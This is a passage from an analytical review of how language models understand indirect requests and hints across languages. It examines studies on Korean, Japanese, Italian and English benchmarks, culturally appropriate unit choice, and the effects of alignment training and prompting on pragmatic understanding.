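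Indirect requests made up 52% of the 295 relevant utterances. On average, 75% of a participant's utterances were indirect in the restaurant setting, but only 16% were indirect when the task was to have the robot knock down towers of cans. English speakers have customary phrases for ordering from a waiter, and they used them with the robot, but they have none for the tower task. Participants whose robot didn't understand indirect requests used fewer of them, but the median share was still 40%.

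Robots and chatbots both lack face, so that lack cannot explain the gap between the two tasks. Habit explains it better. People learn to associate a way of asking with a situation, and they may keep using it there even when it no longer serves its original purpose.

In *Cultural Differences in Indirect Speech Act Use and Politeness in Human-Robot Interaction*, Seok, Hwang and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with Korean speakers, who rarely used indirect requests and more often used honorifics, especially in the setting with familiar customs. Seok and colleagues conclude that English and Korean speakers differ in how they express politeness to robots as well as to people. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so something other than language may account for part of the difference. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that people keep their national habits of requesting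 when they speak to a machine.

*Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation of banking app* (2026) describes a resource for training a bank's automated customer service. The paper distinguishes six styles of Korean verb ending, which show the speaker's relationship to the hearer, but the resource uses four categories because two of the styles are becoming rare. One of its patterns produces an honorific question meaning roughly "Would you open an account for me?" Including this pattern prepares the system for customers who speak this way, but doesn't show how often customers do so.

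Ide's account of Japanese applies here too, since a speaker must still choose a verb form when the hearer has no face to protect. An English speaker can leave out "please" and still have a complete sentence, but a Korean speaker who leaves out the honorific has to use some other ending, which carries its own social meaning.

The results may still partly support the argument. *The role of linguistic indirectness and honorifics in achieving linguistic politeness*, which analyses questionnaire answers from 50 Korean speakers, notes that Koreans also use indirectness to be polite to other people. Seok's participants may have dropped this indirectness with the robot but kept the honorifics. To find out, researchers would need to watch Koreans make the same requests of a human waiter.

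### Chatbot prompts in other languages

No count like Šekrst and Karlić's seems to exist for Japanese, Korean, Arabic or Hindi. The Korean findings may not carry over to chatbots, because a robot that enters the room and introduces itself is a more sociable partner than a text box. Korean users can also avoid honorifics by typing fragments like "account opening", which have no verb and so need no ending to mark politeness. If Korean users write in fragments as English speakers do, many of their prompts may be neither polite nor impolite.

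Researchers already have data they could use to check this. ShareChat covers 101 languages, and Šekrst and Karlić encourage others to extend their work to those languages. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT, collected from April 2023 through April 2024. About 47% of the turns were not in English, including 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. About 2% of the users' internet addresses, or roughly 4,000, were in Japan.

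Deciding what to count is harder. Labelling each prompt as either polite or not works tolerably in English, but Šekrst and Karlić point out that in Japanese it could mark far too many prompts as polite or far too few, depending on which verb form the coders took as neutral.

One study has compared users across languages, though it didn't measure directness. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used WildChat to study mirroring, the largely unconscious habit of picking up the other speaker's words. She measured it as

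P(the reply has a feature, given that the message before it had it) − P(the reply has the feature)

On average, English-speaking users were 3.5 percentage points more likely than usual to use a given type of function word, such as a pronoun or article, after ChatGPT had used it. In two collections of conversations between people, the average increases ranged from 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points. Users also mirrored the chatbot in the seven other languages she studied, which included Chinese, Russian and Turkish.

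So people keep some of their conversational habits when they talk to a machine. This only slightly weakens the view of the chatbot as a mere tool, since a person can echo someone's pronouns and still order them about. Blevins compared chatbot conversations with human ones only in English, so her figures cannot show whether Turkish speakers, for example, mirror a chatbot as much as they mirror each other.

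Users may also be vague for reasons unrelated to manners. In *Vibe to Code*, Sato (2026) watched five experienced designers in Japan work with AI tools while thinking aloud. Some gave exact specifications and then deliberately went back to loose ones, such as asking for a more trustworthy atmosphere, to see what the tool would suggest. Five designers cannot represent Japanese users, and nothing suggests that this habit is specific to Japan. The study does show that people sometimes make vague requests even to a tool that has no face to protect.

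### Requests that people wrote to each other

Even if every user spoke plainly to chatbots, models would still have to handle requests that people make to other people. Writers phrase those requests with the recipient's face in mind, so a model that reads them later encounters hints meant for someone else.

Suppose a junior employee emails her director, "I noticed that the room for Thursday hasn't been confirmed yet." An AI assistant that sorts the director's messages could file this as information when she hoped he would confirm the room. She may never have used the assistant herself, so how people talk to machines doesn't affect her wording.

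Meeting notes raise the same problem with several speakers. To list the tasks, a model has to decide which remarks were requests and whom they were for. If someone says, "It would be a pity if the supplier heard this from somebody else," a model that misses the request leaves a phone call off the list, while one that reads too much into the remark gives a colleague a job that nobody asked him to do. The participants may not notice either mistake until later, whereas a chatbot user who gets the wrong answer can rephrase the question immediately.

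A translator has to convey the request as well as recognize it. If a model translates the Tamil invitation to "wet your hands and go" word for word, an English-speaking guest probably won't realize they are being invited to eat. The model also has to judge how strong the request should sound in the new language, as with the email asking a Japanese supervisor for more time.

Companies often develop customer service chatbots from records of customers writing to human staff, but customers write more bluntly to chatbots. Zhang and Yu trained a small model on about 13,000 messages to human agents, then tested how well it identified what customers wanted in 1,357 messages to chatbots. Adding terser and politer rewrites of the training messages improved its accuracy by 2.9% relative to the original model. Training on the terse rewrites alone lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though they were meant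 to resemble what chatbot users write. Zhang and Yu didn't test the reverse case, in which a model trained on blunt messages summarizes a polite complaint to a human agent.

A single prompt can also contain both kinds of request. A user may type "Write a reply to my aunt" and paste in her message, in which she says he looks thin. His request is direct, but to write a suitable reply, the model has to recognize that his aunt is showing concern. If he pastes the message without an instruction, as more users now do, the model has to work out what both he and his aunt want.

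## Whether accuracy falls faster with indirectness outside English

If models misread hints only because they are poor at inference, their accuracy should fall about equally in every language as requests become less direct. If instead a model has a weak grasp of Korean, it should do worse in Korean than in English even on conventional requests like "Can you open the window?" A model that follows English-speaking conventions might have learned the standard Korean phrases for requests, but its accuracy in Korean should fall further behind its accuracy in English as hints become vaguer, because vaguer hints depend more on what the speaker and hearer take for granted.

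The closest comparison so far is between English and Korean, and it doesn't fit any of these predictions well. Accuracy falls sooner in Korean, but it falls at least as far in English.

### English and Korean at three levels

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) introduces READI, a test with 45 items in English and 57 in Korean. Each item has a generated picture of people in a setting such as an office or a shop, a remark by one of them, and four interpretations to choose from.

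In one Korean item, the person on the right of the picture says, "I think that spot over there is empty." The model has to choose whether the speaker is explaining that there is an empty space, scolding a driver for not noticing it, telling someone to run over and hold it, or suggesting that they park there. The last answer is correct. The sentence doesn't mention parking, so the model is supposed to get that from the picture.

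The items cover three levels of indirectness, based on the scale from Blum-Kulka's project. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Level | Example | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally indirect | "Can you open the window?" | 80% | 77% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 85% | 58% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 45% | 50% |

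Nearly all of the gap between English and Korean is at the middle level of indirectness, where the models scored 27 points lower in Korean. On mild hints, they scored slightly higher in Korean. From conventional requests to mild hints, accuracy fell by 35 points in English and 27 in Korean.

The Korean figure for conventional requests is shaky. The eight models' separate scores average 82%, not 77%, and very few Korean items are at this level. One model, InternVL 3.5, got all the conventional requests right and about 43.5% of the hints, but only 49% of the Korean items overall. If x is the share of conventional requests, then

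x + 0.435 × (1 − x) = 0.49, so x ≈ 0.10

That is only five or six items. But even with the higher figure of 82%, accuracy falls no more in Korean (32 points) than in English.

The English results are also odd because the models did better on strong hints than on conventional requests. Difficulty must therefore depend on the content of individual items as well as on indirectness. With about 15 English items per level, one item changes a model's score by nearly seven points. Kim and colleagues adapted the English items from published research on requests, whereas native speakers wrote the Korean dialogues for scenarios designed for the test. The Korean strong hints may therefore simply be harder than the English ones. Scores from native speakers would help settle this, but READI has no human baseline.

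### Which models account for the gap

The eight models differ greatly. HyperCLOVA, A.X-4.0-VL-Light and KoLLaVA had special training in Korean.

| Model | English, all items | Korean, all items | English, strong hints | Korean, strong hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 88% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 78% | 100% | 82% |
| HyperCLOVA | 78% | 79% | 93% | 81% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 76% | 52% | 93% | 48% |
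| A.X-4.0-VL-Light (8B) | 76% | 52% | 93% | 52% |
| InternVL 3.5 (8B) | 76% | 49% | 87% | 43% |
| LLaVA (7B) | 51% | 25% | 73% | 31% |
| KoLLaVA (7B) | 29% | 33% | 40% | 34% |

The three commercial models with the highest scores did about equally well in both languages overall, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. The open models with 8 billion parameters account for most of the gap between languages. On strong hints, they scored 41 to 45 points lower in Korean than in English, compared with 11 to 18 points for the commercial models. LLaVA did no better than chance in Korean, and KoLLaVA did little better than chance in either language. Excluding those two raises the averages to 92%, 94% and 53% in English and 100%, 66% and 59% in Korean, but the pattern stays the same.

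This favours the view that the gap comes from training data and model ability. The 8-billion-parameter models could interpret a strong hint in English and a conventional request in Korean, but often failed on a strong hint in Korean. Perhaps a small model can handle a less familiar language or a difficult inference, but not both. On mild hints, these models averaged 42% in both languages. Their accuracy was already low in English, so it had little room to fall further in Korean.

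The results give less support to the view that models follow English-speaking conventions. If they did, the gap should be largest on mild hints, but the commercial models did better on mild hints in Korean (75%) than in English (64%). An English speaker who tells a driver that a spot looks empty is also suggesting that they park there, so a model that followed English conventions would still reach the right answer. The gap also doesn't appear in every language other than English, since most of the models tested by Cao and colleagues handled indirect speech about as well in Chinese as in English.

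### Whether Korean training helps with vaguer hints

Kim and colleagues conclude instead that Korean commercial models consistently do better than multilingual ones as indirectness increases, and that language-specific training helps with the hardest cases. Their figures don't support this. On strong hints, the Korean commercial group scored 81% and the multilingual group 86%. On mild hints, the scores were 76% and 75%. The Korean group is also a single model, HyperCLOVA, which Gemini 3 beat on mild hints with 83%.

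The open models offer no better evidence. A.X-4.0-VL-Light had Korean training and Qwen3 did not, yet their overall scores were the same in both languages. KoLLaVA did slightly better in Korean than in English, but its scores are too close to chance to mean much.

Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy was more closely correlated with indirectness in English (−0.45) than in Korean (−0.22, not statistically significant). They conclude that the main obstacle in Korean is applying rules of interpretation specific to the language and culture. But if accuracy fell faster in Korean, one would expect a stronger correlation there. The shortage of conventional requests in the Korean set may also have weakened the correlation, because it left few easy items to compare with the hints.

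Kim and colleagues' analysis of the wrong answers is more informative. Models often took a hint as a description of the situation, even when the picture showed a cluttered room or a troubled face. In Korean, they missed some of the meaning of remarks that depended on food customs, expectations about group life or differences between generations. Some errors involved Korean words that imitate a sound or a manner of moving. Unfamiliarity could explain such mistakes, as with the Tamil invitation to "wet your hands and go", even if the models weren't applying habits from English. Kim and colleagues don't report how common each error was.

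### Scores with the wrong pictures

To check whether models needed the pictures, Kim and colleagues paired each remark with a picture from another item. GPT-5.2's score fell from 82% to 73% in English and from 78% to 65% in Korean. Gemini 3's score fell from 93% to 80% in English and from 88% to 81% in Korean. Across the seven models that took this test, the average score fell from 69% to 62% in English and from 54% to 49% in Korean.

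Kim and colleagues take the drop as proof that READI requires models to combine the picture with the words. The pictures clearly help, but the models kept about nine tenths of their accuracy with the wrong ones, so the remarks and answer options must often be enough to find the correct answer. In one English item, a student asks, "Do you think I could borrow your notes from yesterday's class?" and the correct option is that she wants to borrow the notes. Even in the parking item, two of the four options mention parking or a driver, so a model could guess the setting without seeing it.

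Shuffling the pictures only narrowed the gap between languages from about 15 points to 13. The gap should have nearly disappeared if the models had trouble in Korean mainly because they misread Korean scenes, so most of the difficulty was in the text. Kim and colleagues didn't report these results by level, and the pictures may have mattered more for mild hints.

### The same Korean sentence in two settings

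Any comparison between languages uses different sentences in each language, and some sentences are harder than others. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only Korean and putting each sentence in two settings.

In one setting, Younghee is getting ready to go out and asks her husband Cheolsu about the weather. He answers, "It's nice outside." In the other, the couple have a free weekend, and Younghee says the same thing after seeing Cheolsu lie on the sofa all day. Cheolsu is giving information, while Younghee is suggesting that they go out. The model chooses from four labels for what the speaker is doing: the correct one, the one that would be correct in the other setting, and two others picked at random.

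A model that gets the direct version right has probably understood the sentence. If it then gets the indirect version wrong, it probably didn't use the setting, because the Korean words are identical. The design therefore separates inference from knowledge of vocabulary and grammar better than READI does. But the two scores must be considered together, because a model that always chose the literal label would get every direct version right and every indirect version wrong.

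In 40 of the test's 120 such pairs, the indirect version is a statement used to get someone to do something. In the rest, the statement makes a promise or expresses a feeling, as praise does. Koo and colleagues tested 12 now-old models and 52 South Koreans aged 20 to 30. The table shows some of the results.

| Who answered | Direct versions | Indirect versions | Statements used as requests |
|---|---|---|---|
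| Native speakers | 75% | 80% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 75% | 63% |
| Mistral-large | 84% | 56% | 38% |
| Solar-10.7B | 84% | 46% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 31% | 26% |
| Mistral-medium | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 37% | 19% |

Mistral-medium did better than the native speakers on the direct versions and far worse on the indirect ones, because it favoured the literal answer whatever the setting. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance on statements used as requests, which suggests that it tended to choose the literal label rather than guess at random. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, was the only model that, like people, did slightly better on the indirect versions.

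Requests were the hardest category for people too, partly because some of the expected answers are doubtful. In one item, a restaurant worker tells people waiting in line, "It's sold out," and the expected answer is that the worker is suggesting they go elsewhere. All 52 native speakers and all 12 models chose "providing information" instead, so the expected answer is probably wrong. In another item, someone points at an air conditioner and says, "It's too cold," and 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognized a request. The gesture makes the purpose fairly obvious, and the remark is close to the stock example "It's cold in here."

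These results favour the explanation based on ability. Most models understood the Korean sentences well enough to answer the direct versions but couldn't use the setting, though the best model nearly could. The models' ranking on Park and colleagues' test of implied meaning was also much closer to their ranking on the indirect versions (a Kendall's tau of 0.73) than to their ranking on the direct versions (0.31). One result does point to an English default, because Llama 3 replied in English to about 77% of the Korean questions when asked to explain the remarks in its own words. But a model can reply in English without applying English conventions to the remark. Koo and colleagues had no English version of their test, so their results can't show whether models would have done better in English.

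### How certain people are about hints in Italian

The restaurant item raises the question of how far people agree about hints. Orsini and Brunato, in *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*, studied this in Italian by asking for ratings instead of a single answer. They also put conventional forms in two settings. In one example, Fausto asks Margherita *Puoi guidare?* ("Can you drive?") as they go out to eat. If he is tired, he is asking her to drive, but if she has a headache, he may be asking whether she is well enough to.

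Twenty-one native speakers and three older models rated how plausible each interpretation was, from 1 to 5. The test items also included hints with no fixed form, not all of which were requests. Each cell in the table gives the average rating of the indirect meaning, then that of the literal meaning.

| Who rated | Conventional form, indirect setting | Conventional form, literal setting | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
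| Native speakers | 4.6 / 2.6 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 4.2 / 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 / 2.9 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 4.8 / 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.2 / 2.3 | 3.5 / 3.1 | 3.4 / 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.9 / 3.8 | 4.3 / 4.5 | 3.4–3.5 / 4.4–4.5 |

Native speakers preferred the indirect meaning by 2.1 points for conventional requests and similar forms, but by only 0.9 points for hints. A person who hints may mean both the literal and the indirect meaning, so some of the decline with indirectness reflects real ambiguity. READI's mild hints may be ambiguous too, so a model that chose another answer may sometimes have had a good reason. People were also divided about conventional forms in settings that Orsini and Brunato designed to favour the literal meaning, which may help explain why Koo's participants got a quarter of the direct versions wrong.

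Llama 3's ratings differed from people's. In the indirect setting, it rated the indirect meaning of conventional forms about a point higher than the literal one, but it rated the literal meaning of hints higher by the same amount. GPT-4o rated the indirect meaning of hints clearly higher, and its ratings of hints followed those of native speakers fairly closely (an average correlation of 0.73, against 0.14 for Llama 3). Since both models rated the same Italian sentences, this again suggests that the difference comes from ability or training. The comparison can't show which, because a larger model has usually seen more Italian as well.

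One pair in the study counts slightly against the view that models follow English conventions. *Si può sapere cosa stai facendo?* literally means "Is it possible to know what you are doing?" Fausto says it once when Margherita is about to put sugar in the pasta water, and once when he smells something good from the kitchen. In the first case it is a reproach, which the literal English translation normally wouldn't be. All three models rated the interpretation as a reproach high in the first case and gave it the lowest possible rating in the second, much as native speakers did. But Margherita's mistake makes the reproach easy to recognize, and the example doesn't test understanding of requests.

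### Unspoken meaning in Japanese videos

A host in Japan who offers a guest another cup of coffee may be politely signalling that it is time to leave. *NARU* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of 1,481 multiple-choice questions about long Japanese videos. A guest who accepts the coffee takes the host too literally, as does the guest in the Tamil example who explains why he is in a hurry, though they make opposite mistakes.

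NARU groups indirect requests with irony, euphemism and the difference between what people say in public and what they privately think, in a category called subtext, so they have no separate score. Gemini 3 Flash answered 57% of the 148 subtext questions correctly, compared with 68% of all the questions on culture and 84% of those on the story. Gemini 3 Pro answered 64% of the subtext questions correctly. These scores suggest that Japanese hints are especially hard even for strong models.

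The results were quite different when Huang and colleagues removed the answer options from 500 of the questions. An AI judge checked what share of the facts in the reference answer appeared in each model's answer. Gemini 3 Flash included 93% of the facts on subtext questions, its best result in any category, and subtext was also the best category for the other two Gemini models. Part of the reason is that the judge gave credit for incomplete answers, and questions about culture often include a description of the interaction that the model has to interpret. Huang and colleagues had also rewritten many of the multiple-choice options to make them hard to guess without the video.

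Neither format can show whether accuracy falls faster in Japanese, because NARU has no English version and no human baseline. A further experiment gives some support to the training-data explanation. When the models received 128 frames from each video instead of 8, their scores on the story questions rose by 1.4 to 20.5 points, while the change on the culture questions ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 10. The extra frames helped less with unspoken meaning, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the models lacked relevant knowledge from training. That would be consistent with the small effect of the pictures in READI.

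### The cost of being indirect in English

Recent models still lose accuracy on indirect requests in English. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests to email assistants. They had a language model rewrite each request as a hint, a stated need, an observation or an expression of uncertainty, and kept only the versions that preserved the original request. As a control, they also had the requests rewritten in a direct style. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with changes in percentage points.

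| Task | Original requests | Indirect versions | Direct versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from an email archive | 92.8% | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Conversations that require several software tools | 52.7% | −22.4 | −2.0 |
| Email tasks in a simulated office | 90.7% | −10.7 | −2.6 |

The small changes for the direct versions show that rewriting alone didn't cause the losses. However, very formal requests lowered the scores on the last two tasks by 13.9 and 12.2 points, so indirectness may not be the only departure from a plain style that lowers scores. With both indirect and formal requests, the main problem was that the assistants left out required actions. They didn't take significantly more wrong actions. This resembles under-interpretation and is easy to miss because an assistant can reply fluently after doing only part of the work.

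Such losses in English mean that a model's failure on a Korean hint isn't in itself evidence of a problem with Korean. They also matter for the argument that people speak plainly to machines, since users who don't will get less done. Chen and colleagues tested only English, including four simulated varieties. Simulated Indian English lowered the success rate in the tool conversations by 14.7 points, but the simulation changed the grammar of the requests without reproducing how Indian speakers ask for things. Running the same comparison with requests written by native speakers of Korean or Hindi would show whether indirectness lowers success more in those languages than in English.

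## Whether models use the cultural knowledge they have, and what training changes

A model that takes a Korean hint for a plain remark may never have learned how Koreans hint, or it may have learned this and failed to use it. Arif and colleagues point out that a model can encode a norm without relying on it. More Korean training text would help with missing knowledge, but unused knowledge may need only a different prompt or different alignment training. In the taarof results, DeepSeek V3 did far better in Persian than in English, which suggests that models do leave knowledge unused.

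### Guessing a user's country and choosing units

The clearest test of whether models use the cultural knowledge they have concerns units of measurement. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) introduces CAPRI, a set of 4,992 English conversations between a user and a chatbot about a picture. In one, a customer gives his name as Antoine and a phone number in the French format, then asks for the reading on a thermometer marked in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. In other versions, the customer is James, an American, or Zhang Wei, who is Chinese. The conversations cover ten countries, and 3,672 of them end with a question about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, for which each country has a usual unit or currency.

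The models had two separate tasks, naming the user's country and answering the user's question. The prompt for the second task included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's preferences and cultural background, but none to work out what that background was.

With no cues, the models almost never named the right country, but they chose the right units in roughly 30% to 60% of cases because a metric guess is right for most countries. One cue raised their accuracy on the country to about 80%, while their choice of units improved much more slowly. With two cues, they almost always named the right country but still chose the right units less often. The gap narrowed when the user said "I am from France", except for Llama 3.2, which often failed to match a country to its units even when the user named it.

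Miao and colleagues also asked people who had lived in these countries to answer as the chatbot. Participants chose a suitable unit 91% of the time, excluding those who misunderstood the task. On American conversations mixed in as a check, they did so only 75% of the time, so people sometimes use the wrong convention too.

An ideal assistant would consider each country B that the user might come from and weigh the answers accordingly:

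P(answer | conversation) = Σ_B P(answer | conversation, B) × P(B | conversation)

Suppose the cues make it 80% likely that the user is French and 20% likely that he is American. If French users always want Celsius and Americans never do, Celsius is the right choice with a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Most of the models could estimate both parts of this sum when asked about them separately, but they often failed to combine them.

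### Reasoning about the user first

Models chose the right unit more often when they reasoned before answering, and more often still when the prompt told them to infer the user's background first. With that instruction, the best models chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country. The instruction contained no facts about France or Celsius, so the improvement must have come from knowledge the models already had. Smaller Qwen and Gemma models still chose the right unit clearly less often than they named the right country, so poor reasoning also contributes.

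Running the whole test on the researchers' hardware took one hour with direct answers and five hours with reasoning. A user who asks for an oven temperature may not want to wait five times as long to get it in the right unit.

Reasoning also can't supply facts that a model never learned. *CultureScope* (2025), a test of cultural understanding, found that models did better on questions about Chinese culture when they reasoned at length, but found no similar advantage for Spanish-speaking cultures. Cao and colleagues found that reasoning prompts helped some models with implied meaning and slightly hurt others.

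The conversation's language is another cue to the user's country. Miao and colleagues translated the 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model easily identified the country from the language alone, but with no other cue it still gave the price in dollars 29% of the time. With two further cues, this fell to 5%. Prompting in the local language therefore led the model to use some of its knowledge, as prompting in Persian did with taarof, but not all of it.

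Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues call the same pattern an "explicit-implicit localization gap" in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They found that models often give English-centred answers even in other languages, but give considerably more local answers when the prompt states the cultural context.

Miao and colleagues' own results complicate the idea of an English default. When a conversation gave no clue to the user's country, the models usually declined to guess, and those that did guess most often chose the United States. Yet they gave prices in dollars while favoring metric units, which Americans generally don't use. How often each unit appears in web text explains only part of this pattern. In a large collection of such text, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies in the test combined, but about 70% of the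 speed units were imperial, and the models still favored metric ones. A model can evidently follow American habits for money and other countries' habits for temperature, so the units it uses are a poor guide to how it handles requests.

### From units to requests

CAPRI tests units of measurement, so its results apply to requests only by analogy. A French user wants Celsius whoever he is talking to, but the meaning of a remark about the cold depends on who makes it and where. CAPRI also tests how a model phrases an answer, and a model could choose the wrong unit for a French user and still understand his hints.

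The formula does show how the same failure would affect requests. Take the Iranian taxi driver who tells a passenger to be his guest, and suppose that such an offer is ritual 95% of the time from an Iranian driver but 20% of the time from other drivers. If the conversation makes it 80% likely that the driver is Iranian, the offer is ritual with a probability of

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80

A model that knows all this but judges the offer as if it came from any other driver would put the probability at 20% and tell the passenger to accept.

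Part of CAPRI does involve interpreting words. In 1,320 conversations, the model has to choose an expression for a time or quantity, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening", and the answer may differ between countries. Adding two cultural cues to an otherwise neutral conversation changed the answer 5.6% of the time for the larger Qwen model and 7.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These questions have no agreed correct answers, so nobody can say whether the changes were improvements.

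### Understanding implied meaning at each stage of training

Alignment training might explain why models don't use knowledge they have, since it shapes how they respond. Earlier research treated it as the main source of their ability to understand implied meaning. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and an indirect answer, such as "I have a lot of work to do" in reply to an invitation, and asked whether the answer meant yes or no. Only models trained on examples of instructions and good responses did much better than chance.

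Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, point out that many of these better models were commercial, and their developers had not disclosed how they were trained. They repeated the test on newer models trained only to predict text, which did much better than the earlier ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored 57.7%, where guessing would score 50%. The new models scored between 63.8% and 75.5%, and the lowest-scoring one had only 0.6 billion parameters. Much of the ability therefore comes from predicting text, before any alignment training.

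Yu and colleagues then tested open models after text prediction, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference optimization of the kind that taught Llama 3 taarof. They used short dialogues with two possible replies. In one dialogue, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other person either admits to having been slack lately or says, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what the speaker meant by each reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

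GPT-4.1 compared explanations from different stages and chose the better one. The table shows how often it preferred the explanation from the later stage.

| Model | Fine-tuning over text prediction only | Preference optimization over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
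| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

Alignment training as a whole helped every model, although fine-tuning alone made the largest OLMo-2 model slightly worse. Explanations that improved did so mostly by identifying the speaker's purpose better. After preference optimization, they also improved more often by accounting for social roles and politeness, which matter a good deal for requests.

The amount of text a model had learned from also mattered. Before any alignment training, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 6.48 out of 10 for its explanations, while an OLMo-2 model with 7 billion scored 6.13. The Qwen3 model had learned from about nine times as much text, which fits the view that training data explains much of the difference between models.

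The win rates probably overstate how much alignment training improves understanding. The training also teaches models to write clear, well-organized explanations, and a judge may prefer these even when the interpretation is no better. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's judgements largely agreed with human ones, but people may favour clear writing too. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, so a model could also raise its win rate by learning to explain things the way another aligned model does. The test didn't separate indirect speech from humour or irony. One organization, AI2, did the alignment training for every model in the table.

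### Over-interpretation and missed requests

Alignment training could also make models too ready to find hidden meanings, since it rewards them for being helpful. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?* by putting the same sentence in two settings. "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request at dinner, but it is a literal question when a physiotherapist is testing how far a patient can move his arm. For each of about 3,000 sentences, the model had to choose between an implied and a literal meaning.

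All nine models scored 5.5 to 18 percentage points lower overall when the literal meaning was correct. They had particular trouble with sentences that people rarely use literally. When a logic professor said "War is war" to illustrate that everything is identical to itself, all nine took it to mean that war is cruel.

Requests showed the opposite pattern. When a question about ability was meant as a request, the models recognized it 67% of the time on average, and when it was a real question, they were right 95% of the time. All nine models missed requests more often than they mistook real questions for requests. For a second group, indirect requests about actions, the averages were 72% and 84%, and seven of the nine models followed the same pattern. Reducing over-interpretation in general could therefore make models miss even more requests.

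Li and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes over-interpretation worse, but their evidence is thin. They compared two models before and after it.

| Model | Stage | Implied meaning correct | Literal meaning correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Before | 88.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | After | 89.3% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Before | 91.0% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | After | 91.2% | 73.1% |

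No score changed by more than one point. With about 3,000 sentences in each setting, sampling error alone is about 0.8 points for the literal scores, so changes this small may be due to chance. Nearly all of the bias was there before alignment training. However, the "before" scores match those in the paper's main results, which the researchers got using the developers' commercial services. This raises some doubt about whether the "before" versions had no alignment training.

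### Whether alignment training causes the gap between languages

Someone who blames alignment training for the gap between languages has to show that the gap grows during it. If E is a model's accuracy on English requests and K its accuracy on Korean ones, the change in the gap is

(E_after − K_after) − (E_before − K_before)

Suppose a model understands 60% of English requests and 50% of Korean ones before alignment training. If it reaches 85% and 75% afterwards, the training helped both languages equally and the gap stays at 10 points. If English reaches 85% but Korean only 65%, the gap doubles to 20 points, and the training caused half of it. Testing only the finished model would reveal a gap in either case, but not where it came from.

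None of the studies cited here compares how well a model understands requests in several languages before and after alignment training. Yu and colleagues tested different stages of training, but their dialogues were in English. Li and colleagues found a similar bias towards implied meanings in Chinese sentences (10.8 points), but they compared two kinds of setting rather than two stages of training. The claim that alignment training causes the gap is therefore untested, though it is plausible, since models may learn from raters who mostly judge English conversations.

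The kind of preferences a model learns from may matter more than the method. Preference optimization might spread English habits, but using it to teach Llama 3 Persian taarof brought the model close to native speakers' scores. Yu and colleagues tested models whose earlier training stages are openly available, so researchers could compare the same model across stages. This would require matched requests in each language and a way to question models that haven't yet learned to follow instructions.

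### Prompts that explain implied meaning

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than retraining a model. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested prompts that summarized either Grice's account or relevance theory, a later theory of how hearers infer what speakers mean, and told models to reason through it. The models scored up to 9.6% higher than when the prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning. In larger models, just naming the theories raised scores by about 1% to 3%. Since a name doesn't explain a theory, these models must already have learned something about the theories that they weren't using.

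A model can score better on tests without users noticing a difference. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked 84 people to rate answers to 30 prompts with an implied purpose. For half of the answers, they had told the model what kind of purpose the prompt had. The table shows how much this raised the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Implied purpose | Example | Relevance | Quality |
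|---|---|---|---|
| To get guidance | "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| To share a feeling | "I feel so relieved today" | +0.36 | +0.33 |
| To get an explanation | "I keep hearing about X and I do not get it" | +0.21 | +0.07 |

The gains for prompts that sought an explanation were small enough that they could be due to chance. In a follow-up, 29 people compared pairs of answers and preferred the one written with the extra information 67.6% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because the ten pairs came from cases where the earlier ratings differed most.

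In ordinary use, nobody tells the model what a remark is for. Hota and Jokinen also asked 51 people to classify the prompts, and about 72% of them chose the most common answer for a typical prompt. GPT-4o chose that answer for 26 of the 30 prompts, but GPT-3.5 for only 10, no better than guessing. If a weak model had to classify a remark before answering, a wrong classification could make its answer worse, for example by leading it to give advice to someone who only wanted sympathy. The study used old models. It also didn't compare languages, so it can't show whether this kind of prompting would help more with Korean hints than with English ones.

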